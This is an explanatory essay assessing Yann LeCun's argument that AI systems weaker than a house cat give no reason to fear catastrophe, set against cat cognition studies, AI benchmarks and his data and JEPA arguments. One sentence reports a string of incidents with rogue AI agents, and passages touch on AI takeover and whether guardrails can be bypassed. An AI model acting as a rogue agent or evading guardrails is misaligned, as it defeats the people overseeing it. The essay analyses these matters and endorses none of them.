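# "Dumber than a house cat": whether weak AI systems today are a reason to dismiss catastrophic risk

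## What LeCun and Clegg said, and the argument their remarks make

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's counterpart to the Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. He set up the AI research laboratory at Meta (then Facebook) in 2013, became the company's chief AI scientist in 2018, and has since left to found AMI Labs. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI may come to threaten humanity, but LeCun thinks they are wrong. Since 2023 he has often argued that AI systems are not yet as intelligent as a dog or a house cat, so it is too early to worry about them wiping people out.

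### Terms

Most of LeCun's remarks concern large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the start of a sentence, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. This loop is called "autoregressive" because each new token depends on the text so far. LeCun uses the word with some scorn. In June 2023 he said that people who fear catastrophe have in mind "auto-regressive LLMs that kind of spew nonsense sometimes" (Kahn, 2023, *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*).

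Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the network, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model remotely, or it can publish them so that anyone can run and modify the model. Published weights are called open weights or, more loosely, open source. Nobody can undo publication. Meta gave its LLaMA model only to selected researchers, but the weights soon leaked online and spread well beyond them, according to Kahn. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told the US Congress in 2023 that once weights are public, there is no way to monitor the model's use or take it back, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026).

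Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, a lasting loss of human control or human extinction, either because people misuse it or through its own actions. People use the term loosely. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, for example, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) extends the worry to robots, because they act directly on the physical world and a single flaw can expose a whole class of them to attack. LeCun mostly answers a narrower fear, that AI will take over or end humanity. He discusses misuse less often, though in his written evidence to the US Senate, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he grants that people will use AI "for good and bad ends".

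### The statements, 2023 to 2026

When Meta showed its latest research to journalists in Paris on 13 June 2023, LeCun told them that the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). The next day he spoke at Viva Tech, a technology trade show in the same city. In CNBC's report on the talk, *Artificial intelligence is not yet as smart as a dog* (2023), AI is less smart than a dog in the headline but "barely smarter than a dog" in the opening sentence. Both descriptions are the reporter's wording, and they contradict each other. A day later, Business Insider's *Chatbots like ChatGPT aren't as smart as dogs or cats yet* (2023) extended the comparison to cats.

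In a quotation that Citi Newsroom reprinted, LeCun said today's AI systems "don't have any understanding of the underlying reality of the real world". He said this is because their makers train them only on text. As an example, he said a child can learn to load a dishwasher but an AI system cannot.

In his testimony to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September 2023, LeCun wrote that language models have "limited abilities to reason" and that even the most powerful systems are "quite far from approximating human intelligence". He added that people in the field, including himself, had been surprised at how well the models work. The testimony repeats the dishwasher example but leaves out the comparisons with dogs and cats.

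A month later, LeCun went further than "limited" and said current models are "not capable of real reasoning". He was speaking to the Financial Times shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, in an interview published on 19 October 2023 and reposted by Today in the Markets. He called the debate on existential risk "very premature" and said it would stay that way "until we have a design for a system that can even rival a cat" in its capacity to learn, a qualification that retellings can easily drop. As an illustration, he said that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while no car has taught itself to drive in that time.

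In the Observer article *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (February 2024), LeCun said that a cat "can remember, can understand the physical world, can plan complex actions" and that it reasons better than the biggest language models. According to the article, he believes the fear of powerful AI is largely imaginary because the technology has not reached even the level of a cat. That "because" is the Observer's summary of his view, but it is a fair one, given what he had told the Financial Times.

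In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote about the need to learn how to control machines far more intelligent than people. LeCun replied on X that before anyone treated this as urgent, researchers should have at least "the beginning of a hint" of how to build something that outsmarts a house cat. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, which is mostly an extract from the Wall Street Journal, includes the reply.

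The Journal published columnist Christopher Mims's interview with LeCun on 11 October 2024 under the headline "This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat". LeCun's much-repeated "complete B.S." was his answer to a question about the fear that AIs will "soon grow so powerful that they pose a hazard to us", as Mind Matters quotes it. TechSpot and Slashdot left out "soon" when they retold the exchange, which turned a judgement about the near future into one about AI in general. According to the interview, cats have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity to plan, and LeCun thinks today's leading models have none of these.

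After that LeCun spent more of his time on why language models will not lead to human-level AI. "This is just not going to happen", he said in May 2025 of getting there by scaling them up, as quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. In a lecture in the spring of 2026, he used the phrase "complete BS" again, this time about the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence. He said an industry had bet hundreds of billions of dollars on that expectation (Brown University, 2026). Spending on that scale fits poorly with his own prediction, made in Paris in June 2023 by Kahn's account, that the field would almost completely abandon these models within a few years.

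In July 2026 LeCun posted about robots and cats, extending the comparison from software to machines with bodies. Fortune published an interview with him on 1 October 2026, under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The headline combines two separate answers. LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he had "zero concerns" about a recent string of incidents with rogue AI agents, which he blamed on badly built test environments. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the two answers separately.

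Eleven days later, in Seoul, LeCun again argued from the weakness of the models. He said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that an AI takeover is science fiction, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He also said that current AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. His 2023 statements did not include that exception, and it is a large one for someone who denied at the time that the models did any real reasoning.

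### What exactly falls short of a cat

A comparison between AI and an animal can be about chatbots, robots, learning ability or whether a design exists, and evidence about one of these may have very little bearing on the others.

If the claim is about chatbots, or the leading models of a given year, researchers have to check it by testing those models on tasks that require memory, planning or an understanding of the physical world, and comparing the results with what cats do. A new model can soon change the answer.

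The claim about learning is harder to overturn with exam results, because it concerns how much experience a system needs, as in the example of the 20 hours of driving practice. A system could pass every such exam and still have needed far more examples than any animal meets in its life. It is also less obvious why the claim should reassure anyone, since a system that learned slowly and at great expense may be just as able once the learning is over.

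Tests of existing systems can't settle whether there is a design for something smarter than a cat, so one has to look at research proposals. One of the better-known is LeCun's. In spring 2022 he published an outline of an "autonomous AI" with six modules, among them perception, short-term memory and a world model, his term for a component that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* describes the outline and notes that many questions remain open. In June 2023 Meta released an image model, I-JEPA, that Kahn calls the first step on LeCun's roadmap to safe superhuman intelligence. Completing a first step does not make the roadmap a working design, but it does look like "the beginning of a hint" of one, which is what LeCun asked for on X two years after publishing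 the outline.

The evidence about robots comes from tasks in kitchens and factories, such as clearing a table the robot has not seen before. A robot might fail at these because of its hands, its sensors or its software. Its failure also doesn't show what a program could do without a body, working through a keyboard and a network connection.

### The argument in steps

LeCun gives the parts of his argument in different places, so readers have to put them in order themselves. Here is the argument in order, with the conclusion that Meta's policy depended on.

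1. Current AI systems lack abilities that a cat has.
2. They lack them because of how language models work.
3. So far more capable systems are a long way off.
4. So the danger need not be addressed yet.
5. So companies can openly release the models they have now.

The cat with its four abilities is step 1. For step 2, LeCun gives two different explanations. At Viva Tech he blamed the training material, which was only text. In the Wall Street Journal he blamed the method, saying that the models "are really just predicting the next word" and that their enormous memory makes repetition look like reasoning. Training on video would fix the first problem but might not fix the second. OODA Loop's *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*, which summarises a Financial Times interview, reports him as saying that such models will never reason and plan as people do.

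Step 3 is about timing. LeCun told the Journal that human-level AI could easily take decades, and told the Financial Times that it still needs several "conceptual breakthroughs". This timeline does not follow from step 2 alone. If language models are a dead end, progress has to come from another approach, and how long that will take is a separate question. LeCun is trying to speed it up through AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University.

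In the October 2023 interview, LeCun said he had no doubt that people will have assistants more intelligent than themselves, and he called the prospect exciting. So step 4 is a claim about timing. In the same interview, he supported it by comparing rules for today's models to rules for jet airliners in 1925.

LeCun has other arguments, separate from the cat comparison, about the later period when machines do outstrip people. He says that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that engineers can build "moral character" into the systems, and that a data centre has an off switch. ZDNET's *LLMs aren't even as smart as dogs, says Meta's AI chief scientist* quotes him as saying at Viva Tech that future machines should be "controllable and basically subservient to humans". Refuting the cat comparison would therefore remove his reason for thinking there is plenty of time, but he would still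 expect people to stay in charge.

Step 5 comes mainly from Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. In July 2023, as Meta was releasing Llama 2, he called the models "quite stupid", a remark quoted in the title of Taylor (2023), *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually 'quite stupid'*. This was also a version of step 1, though Clegg did not compare the models to animals or offer a theory of why they are weak. He didn't need a theory, because whether a model is safe to publish depends on what it can do, or help someone do, and not on how far off its successors are. Step 5 therefore depends on step 1 and could hold even if steps 2 to 4 were wrong.

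LeCun wants open release too, but mostly for other reasons. In his Senate testimony he argued that outside developers find and fix weaknesses, that openness spreads access, and that it keeps the United States ahead, though he added that not every model "can or should be open sourced". His remarks on the safety of the models themselves are mixed. In June 2023 he agreed with those worried about AI that language models are not safe, and Kahn reports him saying that people may be able to get around any guardrails easily. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that developers can fine-tune the models (train them a little further) so that they do not give dangerous answers.

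## What cats can do, and how AI systems do on similar tasks

The argument begins with the claim that AI systems lack abilities a cat has. To show that cats have these abilities, LeCun usually relies on his listeners' own experience of cats. On a slide for a talk at Harvard, he wrote only that "any house cat can plan complex actions" (LeCun, 2024). Psychologists have tested cats on all four abilities he lists (a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some reasoning, and planning), though not very often. Vitale Shreve and Udell (2015) reviewed the research in *What's inside your cat's head?* and found much less work on cats than on dogs.

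### Experiments on cats

An animal with a mental model of the physical world should know that a mouse still exists after it runs behind a cupboard. Psychologists call this understanding object permanence. In the simplest test, an experimenter hides food or a toy behind a box while the cat watches, and the cat passes if it looks behind the box. Vitale Shreve and Udell report that cats pass this test easily.

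In a harder test, the experimenter puts the object in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the object there and then shows the cat the empty container. To pass, the cat has to work out that the object is behind the screen. Cats mostly fail, and search in or near the container. *Object Permanence and Working-Memory in Cats* (Goulet et al., 1994) reported four experiments and concluded that cats remember only the movements they have seen and can't infer the ones they haven't.

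Cats do better when the test resembles hunting. In 1992 Dumas tied food to a transparent string and pulled it behind a screen while the approaching cat could not see it. Vitale Shreve and Udell report that the 19 cats found the food in an average of 8.57 out of ten trials. According to *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy* (Forman, Rowe and Leavens, 2025), critics have objected that the design does not rule out simple learned associations.

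Forman and colleagues ran their own tests on 18 cats in the cats' homes, with a toy and two cardboard boxes. Even in the easy version, 56% of the cats did not find the toy, and 42% of those never tried. In the second part, the experimenter hid the toy in one box, blocked the cat's view with a folder, then brought the toy out of either that box or the other one. Infants and dogs tend to look longer at an object that turns up where it should not be, and to explore it more. But the cats were more likely to play with the toy when it came out of the box they had seen it go into. Forman said in the university's announcement that cats "are seemingly unmotivated in research studies" (Harris 2025, *Not So Curious After All*). So a cat that fails one of these tests may not understand the problem, or may not care where the toy is.

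The best evidence that cats can infer something they have not seen comes from *There's no ball without noise* (Takagi and colleagues, 2016). The team shook a box in front of a cat and then turned the box over. It contained metal balls and an electromagnet. With the magnet on, the balls neither rattled nor fell, so the team could make a silent box drop a ball or a rattling box drop nothing. A cat that takes a rattle to mean a ball should find both outcomes odd. The team tested 30 cats in Japanese cat cafés, and on the whole the cats looked longer when the sound and the outcome didn't match.

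*Do cats understand the laws of physics?* (2016), a biologist's account of the experiment from Why Evolution Is True, points out a weakness. After a rattle, the cats looked for about as long whether or not a ball fell out, though a cat expecting a ball should have been most puzzled when none fell. The cats looked longer mainly when a silent box dropped a ball, which might interest a cat for other reasons. In a later experiment, reported in *Socio-spatial cognition in cats*, cats reacted with surprise when their owner's voice seemed to jump from one place to another faster than the owner could have moved. They did not react this way to sounds unrelated to people or other cats. They seem to keep track of where their owner is without looking.

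Cats have done badly at reasoning about cause and effect. In 2009 a team trained cats to get food by pulling a string that ran under a box, then gave them two strings with food on only one. Vitale Shreve and Udell report that the cats did no better than chance, whether the strings ran side by side or crossed. The experimenters suggested that cats may enjoy pulling string even without food.

Their memory for hidden objects is also short. When a cat has to wait before searching, its accuracy drops steeply within ten seconds and is barely above chance after a minute. In a similar test, dogs also stayed above chance at every delay up to a minute (*Duration of dogs' (Canis familiaris) working memory in search for disappearing objects*, 2003). Cats remember some other things for longer. According to Vitale Shreve and Udell, trained cats can tell an image they have seen from a new one with 80% accuracy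 after ten minutes. Physiologists at the University of Alberta stopped cats that had stepped over an obstacle with their front legs but not yet with their hind legs, and distracted them with food. The cats still remembered the obstacle about ten minutes later, according to Mongabay's *Cats have 10-minute short term memory* (2007). None of these tests measures a cat's memory of its home and its people, which lasts for years and is probably closer to what LeCun means by "persistent".

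*Strategy planning in cats (Felis catus) in a progressive elimination task* (2003) tested planning with three food bowls that cats had to empty. The experimenters carried the cats back to the starting point after each visit. The cats tended to choose bowls by distance, nearest first, which is a sensible but very simple rule. Cats did less well in a pilot study by Forman and colleagues, who put a transparent barrier between the cats and the boxes. The cats walked straight up to the barrier, failed to find a way round it and sat down.

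At a summit in Paris, LeCun went further than his slide and said that a house cat "can plan very highly complex actions", Brodsky reports in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. There is little laboratory evidence for that claim. Better evidence comes from what cats do every day, such as judging a jump onto a narrow ledge or catching a fleeing bird. These feats combine sight, balance and timing with some planning, which researchers can't easily separate from the rest. A fair comparison with machines on these feats would also need a robot.

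### Counting neurons

LeCun has also compared cats and language models by size. *Meta’s A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* quotes him as saying in February 2024 that a cat's brain has about 800 million neurons, and that multiplying that by 2,000 gives the number of connections between them. The result is 1.6 trillion, which he said is about the number of parameters (weights) in the largest language models.

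Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, estimated neuron numbers by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid under a microscope. Their one cat had about 1.2 billion neurons, of which 943 million were in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, and only 250 million were in the cerebral cortex. With LeCun's multiplier, the whole brain would have 2.4 trillion connections and the cortex half a trillion, so the estimate varies about fivefold depending on which neurons are counted.

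Even a perfect count would be a poor measure of intelligence. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues found that a brown bear's cortex has almost exactly the same number of neurons as a cat's, despite being about ten times the size. A dog's has 528 million, twice as many as the cat's, yet LeCun uses dogs and cats more or less interchangeably. A connection in a brain is also only loosely like a number in a neural network. Still, if LeCun's figures are roughly right, language models are already as large as a cat's brain, which supports one part of his case, that their shortcomings don't come from being too small.

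### Language models on tests made for animals

In 2019 researchers released Animal-AI, a simulated 3D arena in which a program steers a small ball to reach green and yellow spheres for rewards. The tasks copy laboratory experiments on animals. In some, the program only has to move the ball to a sphere. In others, the sphere rolls out of sight, or the program has to use an object as a tool. More than 60 entrants built programs for the first Animal-AI competition.

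Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in this arena. At each step a model received a picture of the scene and wrote short commands such as "turn 90 degrees" or "go forward 10". It received no new picture until the ball had carried them out. The models attempted 40 tasks that 59 children aged six to ten had already played, and the children did better. The result fits what LeCun was saying that year, but the models are now more than two years old, and the study compared them with children rather than cats.

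More recently, *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine classic experiments on rats and mice into small maps made of text characters. Each language model could move forward, turn left, turn right or stay put. Its instructions were to maximise reward, but they did not include the goal or how to earn the reward, so it had to work these out by trial and error. It could also keep a note of up to 500 characters.

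One of the nine tasks, the radial arm maze, has eight arms with food in four of them. The animal must collect all the food without re-entering an arm. Rodents succeed about 70% of the time. The best open-weight model Bugaud tested succeeded 10% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time. Over all nine tasks, random moves succeeded in 38% of trials, the best open-weight model in 68%, rodents in 78.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 86.7%. These results are close to a direct test of the rat half of LeCun's remark in Paris that the field could not reproduce "cat intelligence or rat intelligence".

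The comparison with rodents is inexact for several reasons. Bugaud took the rodents' scores from published studies that used other procedures, and calls them approximate. Each leading model had ten trials per task in each of three kinds of map, and its score counts only the best kind for each task. On that basis, Claude's lead over the rodents is about seven successes in 90 trials, so it is safer to conclude that Claude did about as well as the rodents than that it did better. The maps also make some tasks much easier than the originals. In the Morris water maze, a mouse has to swim until it finds a platform hidden under the surface, and then remember where it was. On the text map, the platform appears as a symbol, and a simple program that heads for the symbol succeeds every time. The models' training data may also include descriptions of these mazes, since psychologists have been writing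 about them for decades.

Small changes to the set-up also mattered a great deal. One open-weight model's success rate ranged from 20% to 57%, depending on the wording of its instructions, the number of past steps it could see and the number of moves it made at once. A poor score may reflect the test as much as the ability, for AI systems as well as for cats.

### Judging what happens in a scene

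Psychologists often test infants' grasp of physics by showing them something impossible, such as a ball that vanishes behind a screen, and checking whether they look surprised. AI researchers have adapted the method by showing possible and impossible events to models that can process video and asking which are which. Mecattaf and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark of this kind, GRASP, on which models did no better than chance. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, built a harder set of videos called *IntPhys 2*. People got nearly all of them right, while most models again did about as well as chance.

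The widest recent comparison is *CogGym* (2026), which tested 50 language models on 258 psychology experiments on everyday reasoning and measured how closely their answers matched those of human participants. The measure was R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a model's answers account for, where 1 is a perfect match. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments described in text, 0.58 on those with images, and 0.43 on those with video. Comparing people with other people gave a figure above 0.9 for all three.

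Larger and newer models came closer to people, but they improved much more slowly than on tests of mathematics and coding. R² measures how closely a model's answers match people's, not whether they are correct, so a model that avoided a common human mistake would score lower. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain that way, and the weak result on video is roughly what we would expect if LeCun is right that models trained mainly on text learn little about how things move. No one has tested cats on the same videos, so the results compare models only with people.

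### Robots, and how fast they learn

LeCun often makes the comparison by asking about robots. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, from Economist Writing Every Day, quotes him asking, "Where is a robot that's as good as a cat in the physical world?"

In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks by having them control a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The same month, Google DeepMind (2026) announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a model made for robots. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success.

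Packing car parts on a real production line is fairly similar to loading a dishwasher, LeCun's old example of a job AI could not learn, and 96% is a high score. But a production line is far more orderly than a family kitchen, and the same kinds of parts keep arriving. The humanoid in the other test existed only in software, where a fall does no damage. Neither test much resembles what cats are good at, such as jumping onto an unfamiliar wall.

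LeCun cares most about how quickly a robot learns a task, which a success rate does not measure. The slide with the house cat repeats his example of the 17-year-old learner driver and adds a ten-year-old who learns to clear the dinner table "in one shot". At a Meta event, he said that machines "don't stack up" against animals, which learn quickly what works, and added that he was "not talking about particularly smart animals" (Griffin, *‘Godfather of AI’ explains why today’s artificial intelligence ‘sucks’*). To test whether a robot can learn that quickly, researchers would have to give it a physical task unlike anything in its training and count the attempts or hours it needed. A robot that reached 96% after an afternoon of practice would be strong evidence against LeCun, but he would expect one to get there after months of recorded demonstrations.

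*CheeseBench* comes closer to measuring learning speed, because the models had to discover each goal within a few trials. The best models learned about as well as rodents do. But they only had to learn which way to go on a map, using four commands they already had. The task didn't require learning how to move a body, which is the hard part of driving a car or clearing a table.

It is also hard to decide when an animal's learning begins. The young driver's 20 hours of practice come after 17 years of seeing, moving and riding in cars. A kitten is born with a body and nervous system that evolution shaped over millions of years, and a robot has nothing like this unless its makers build or train it in. Even so, kittens depend on early experience. In a 1970 experiment that Vitale Shreve and Udell describe, kittens raised in surroundings with only vertical or only horizontal lines could not afterwards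 detect lines in the other direction. If evolution and childhood count as training, animals seem to learn much less quickly. LeCun can fairly reply that the practical question is how long the next task takes to learn, whatever prepared the animal for it, because a household robot that had to be retrained for every kitchen would not be much use.

### Moravec's paradox and the idea of a ladder

Researchers noticed decades ago that tasks that are easy for animals are hard for machines, and the other way round. They call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The usual explanation is that sight and movement evolved very long ago, so animals see and move without effort and people underrate how difficult this is. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and people find it hard, but that does not make it hard for a computer. LeCun often brings up the paradox. In Paris he said that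 things people think of as uniquely human, such as language and chess, turn out to be "easy, relatively", while the things people and animals do without thinking are "actually very complicated".

Not everyone accepts the half about what is easy for machines. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Brodsky that humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, and that he had seen nothing like that process in deep learning. On this view, machines are good at using concepts that people have already worked out, but inventing new ones is still hard for both people and machines. AI systems have since proved mathematical theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, so it is no longer easy to separate using existing concepts from inventing new ones, though a proof is different from a new physical theory.

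According to the paradox, machines can do well at things only people do while they are still bad at things every cat does. For example, chess programs were beating world champions when no robot could cross a cluttered room. Calling AI "less intelligent than a cat" suggests a single scale of intelligence, on which a machine would have to pass the cat before it got near human abilities, giving people plenty of warning. If the paradox is true, knowing that a system is not yet as good as a cat tells us little about what else it can do, including whatever might make it dangerous.

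Animals can't be ranked on a single scale either. Cats can find food by a method that resembles hunting but fail to choose between two strings. Even very simple programs have uneven abilities. Besides the language models, Bugaud tested a basic learning program that is little more than a table of which actions have led to rewards in which situations. It scored 98% on learning to press a lever for food and 100% on learning to avoid a shock, matching or beating rodents, but it scored zero in the mazes.

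LeCun himself has given a strong reason to doubt that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. "There is no such thing as general intelligence", he said on a podcast in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us. His example was chess, which he said people "suck" at because they can't hold enough possible lines of play in memory.

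Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would be the best possible at every task. Hassabis agreed that this cannot exist, because a finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it meets. By a general intelligence he meant one that could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and the large AI models both come close to this. He also said it is amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, even if people play the game imperfectly.

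Hassabis and LeCun both accept that people are better at some things than others, but they disagree about whether to call such a mind general. Their main disagreement is about language models. Hassabis counts today's large AI models among the systems that can in principle learn anything computable, while LeCun thinks language models are a dead end.

Neither position gives the cat comparison much support. If LeCun is right that all intelligence is specialised, "smarter than a cat" has no meaning unless we specify the task. If Hassabis is right, a model's weakness at physical tasks may come from a lack of suitable data or training, and more of both might fix it. On another reasonable reading, LeCun never meant the ladder literally and uses "cat" as shorthand for the four missing abilities, but then we have to consider each ability separately.

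### Which abilities the comparison still fits

For reasoning, the comparison was doubtful in 2023 and is wrong now. Cats can't reliably tell which of two strings has food on the end. AI systems prove theorems, and in Seoul LeCun himself made an exception for mathematics and software.

Given a map in text, the best language models find their way about as well as rodents do. There is little evidence that cats plan better than rodents, so it would be hard to defend a general claim that the models can't plan as well as a cat. Cats are still well ahead when the plan has to be carried out physically, as in stalking a bird.

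The comparison on memory is more mixed than LeCun's remarks suggest. The best models can keep track of which arms of a maze they have visited, while a cat starts to forget where a toy went within seconds. But LeCun specified "persistent" memory, and there cats still have the advantage. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so anything it learns during a task is lost afterwards unless other software saves the text. A cat that learns on Monday where the birds gather will go back on Tuesday without anyone's help.

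LeCun's case is strongest on the physical world. Models' judgements about video are still much worse than people's, though we can only guess whether they are worse than a cat's. Robots can now do useful work in places that people have prepared for them, but none of these results shows a robot moving through an unfamiliar house as well as a cat does, or learning a new physical skill as fast.

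## Whether text is enough to learn how the world works

LeCun attributes the models' weakness in the physical world to their training data, which is mainly text. He thinks text contains too little about how the world works. He supports this with a calculation about a four-year-old child and an explanation of why a method that works for words fails for video.

### A child's eyes and the text of the internet

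In March 2024, LeCun estimated that a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, by the age of four, and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). That comes to 1.15 × 10^15 bytes, which he rounded to 10^15. He put the training text of a large language model at 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. By these estimates, the child has taken in about fifty times as much data as the model.

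LeCun's figures have since changed. Economist Writing Every Day quotes a version from his time at Meta with only one megabyte per second for the optic nerve and 10^14 bytes of text. On 30 November 2026, the Chinese news site IT Home reported a version with two megabytes per second and 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*. The table gives the results without LeCun's rounding.

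| Version | Training text | Optic nerves | Child's total | Child's data ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 20 terabytes | 20 MB per second | 1,150 terabytes | 58 |
| One-megabyte version | 100 terabytes | 1 MB per second | 58 terabytes | 0.6 |
| Reported November 2026 | 60 to 90 terabytes | 2 MB per second | 115 terabytes | 1.3 to 1.9 |

LeCun now treats the two totals as equal, at roughly 10^14 bytes each, as in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The change comes partly from larger training sets but mostly from the estimate for the optic nerves, which is now a tenth or a twentieth of what it was.

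His conclusion has stayed much the same. In 2024 he inferred that most of what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world, and in the version IT Home reported he said that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But the two ratios can't support the same argument. If there is fifty times as much visual data as text, the problem might be a shortage of text, but if the amounts are equal, the problem must be something that text leaves out, which can't be identified by counting bytes.

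Bytes are a poor measure of information. An hour of uncompressed video takes up the same number of bytes whether it shows a blank wall or a busy street. Most of what a child sees at one moment is nearly identical to what it saw a moment before. Much of this repetition remains even after the retina condenses the signals from over 100 million light-sensitive cells to fit about a million nerve fibres per eye. Text is repetitive too, but much less so. A short sentence can report that a glass broke when it hit a stone floor, while a video of the same event takes up millions of bytes.

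Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, raised a version of this objection when he asked LeCun whether language might already contain enough to build an understanding of the physical world. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate representation of what people perceive and think. He asked Fridman to imagine a water bottle rotated by 90 degrees, which people can do without words. This is a better argument than the arithmetic. People seldom write down what everyone can see, so text may well contain little about the facts that a cat or a toddler learns first. Repetition in video is also useful, because a system can learn to predict the hidden part of a scene only if it is related to the visible part.

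Children born blind receive little or nothing through the optic nerves, yet they grow up understanding objects, space, and cause and effect. This suggests that the number of bytes passing through the eye matters less than LeCun's calculation implies. It doesn't show that language is enough, because these children also learn from touch, hearing and their own movements.

The calculation also applies to fewer systems now, because developers train many leading models on images, audio and video as well as text. In 2024 LeCun dismissed the visual extensions of language models as "hacks" and pointed out that developers had not trained them on video. That objection has weakened, though the models' judgements about video are still much worse than people's.

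### World models, and why video is harder than words

LeCun doubts that more video will help much if developers process it the way they process text. He wants AI systems to have a world model, which he sums up as "state, action, next state" in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). If the state is a cup near the edge of a table and the action is a push, the model should predict a cup on the floor. A system with such a model can plan before it acts by choosing a goal and looking for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will reach it. The state only has to include the parts of the world that matter for the action.

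A language model can give a probability for every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. With 100,000 tokens, the prediction is a list of 100,000 numbers that add up to one. A small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values, each with 256 possible settings, so the number of possible frames has more than 470,000 digits. No computer could list a probability for each one. LeCun calls the problem mathematically intractable.

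There are also far too many possible pages of text to list, but language models get round this by predicting one token at a time. Developers can do the same with video by cutting each frame into small squares and treating each square as a token. LeCun told Manyika that people have tried this and "it doesn't work that well", because the input doesn't contain most of the details the system has to predict. When a camera pans across a room, a system might predict a wall and a light, but it can't predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. If it has to produce a single picture, it minimizes its error on each pixel by averaging all the possible pictures, which produces a blur.

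Today's video generators produce sharp pictures, so "intractable" is too strong if it means that software can't produce a plausible next frame. Many of them start from random noise and remove it step by step, which produces one possible video without listing the probabilities of the others. LeCun's claim about what systems learn from predicting video is more defensible. He told Fridman that his colleagues at Meta had spent about ten years training networks to predict video or restore damaged images, hoping that the networks would form useful internal descriptions of a scene. He called the result "essentially a complete failure". The same networks did much better at recognising objects when the researchers trained them on labelled images.

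### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of the missing part of a scene without having to produce the pixels. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, trained a large JEPA on video.

1. Software cuts a video clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. A neural network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, known as a representation.
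3. A second encoder does the same for the whole clip, including the hidden blocks.
4. Another network, the predictor, receives the first encoder's output and the positions of the hidden blocks. It estimates the numbers that the second encoder produced for those blocks.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to make the estimates more accurate.

In symbols, training minimises ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖. Here x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip, E and Ē are the two encoders, P is the predictor, and Δ marks the hidden positions. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences.

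If the position of each leaf on a tree is unpredictable, the encoder can reduce the error by leaving the leaves out of its description. It can keep the path of a thrown ball, which is predictable. But the encoder could also leave everything out. If it gave the same numbers for every clip, prediction would be perfect but useless, a failure LeCun calls collapse. To prevent this, Assran and colleagues set the second encoder's weights to a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights, rather than training the second encoder directly.

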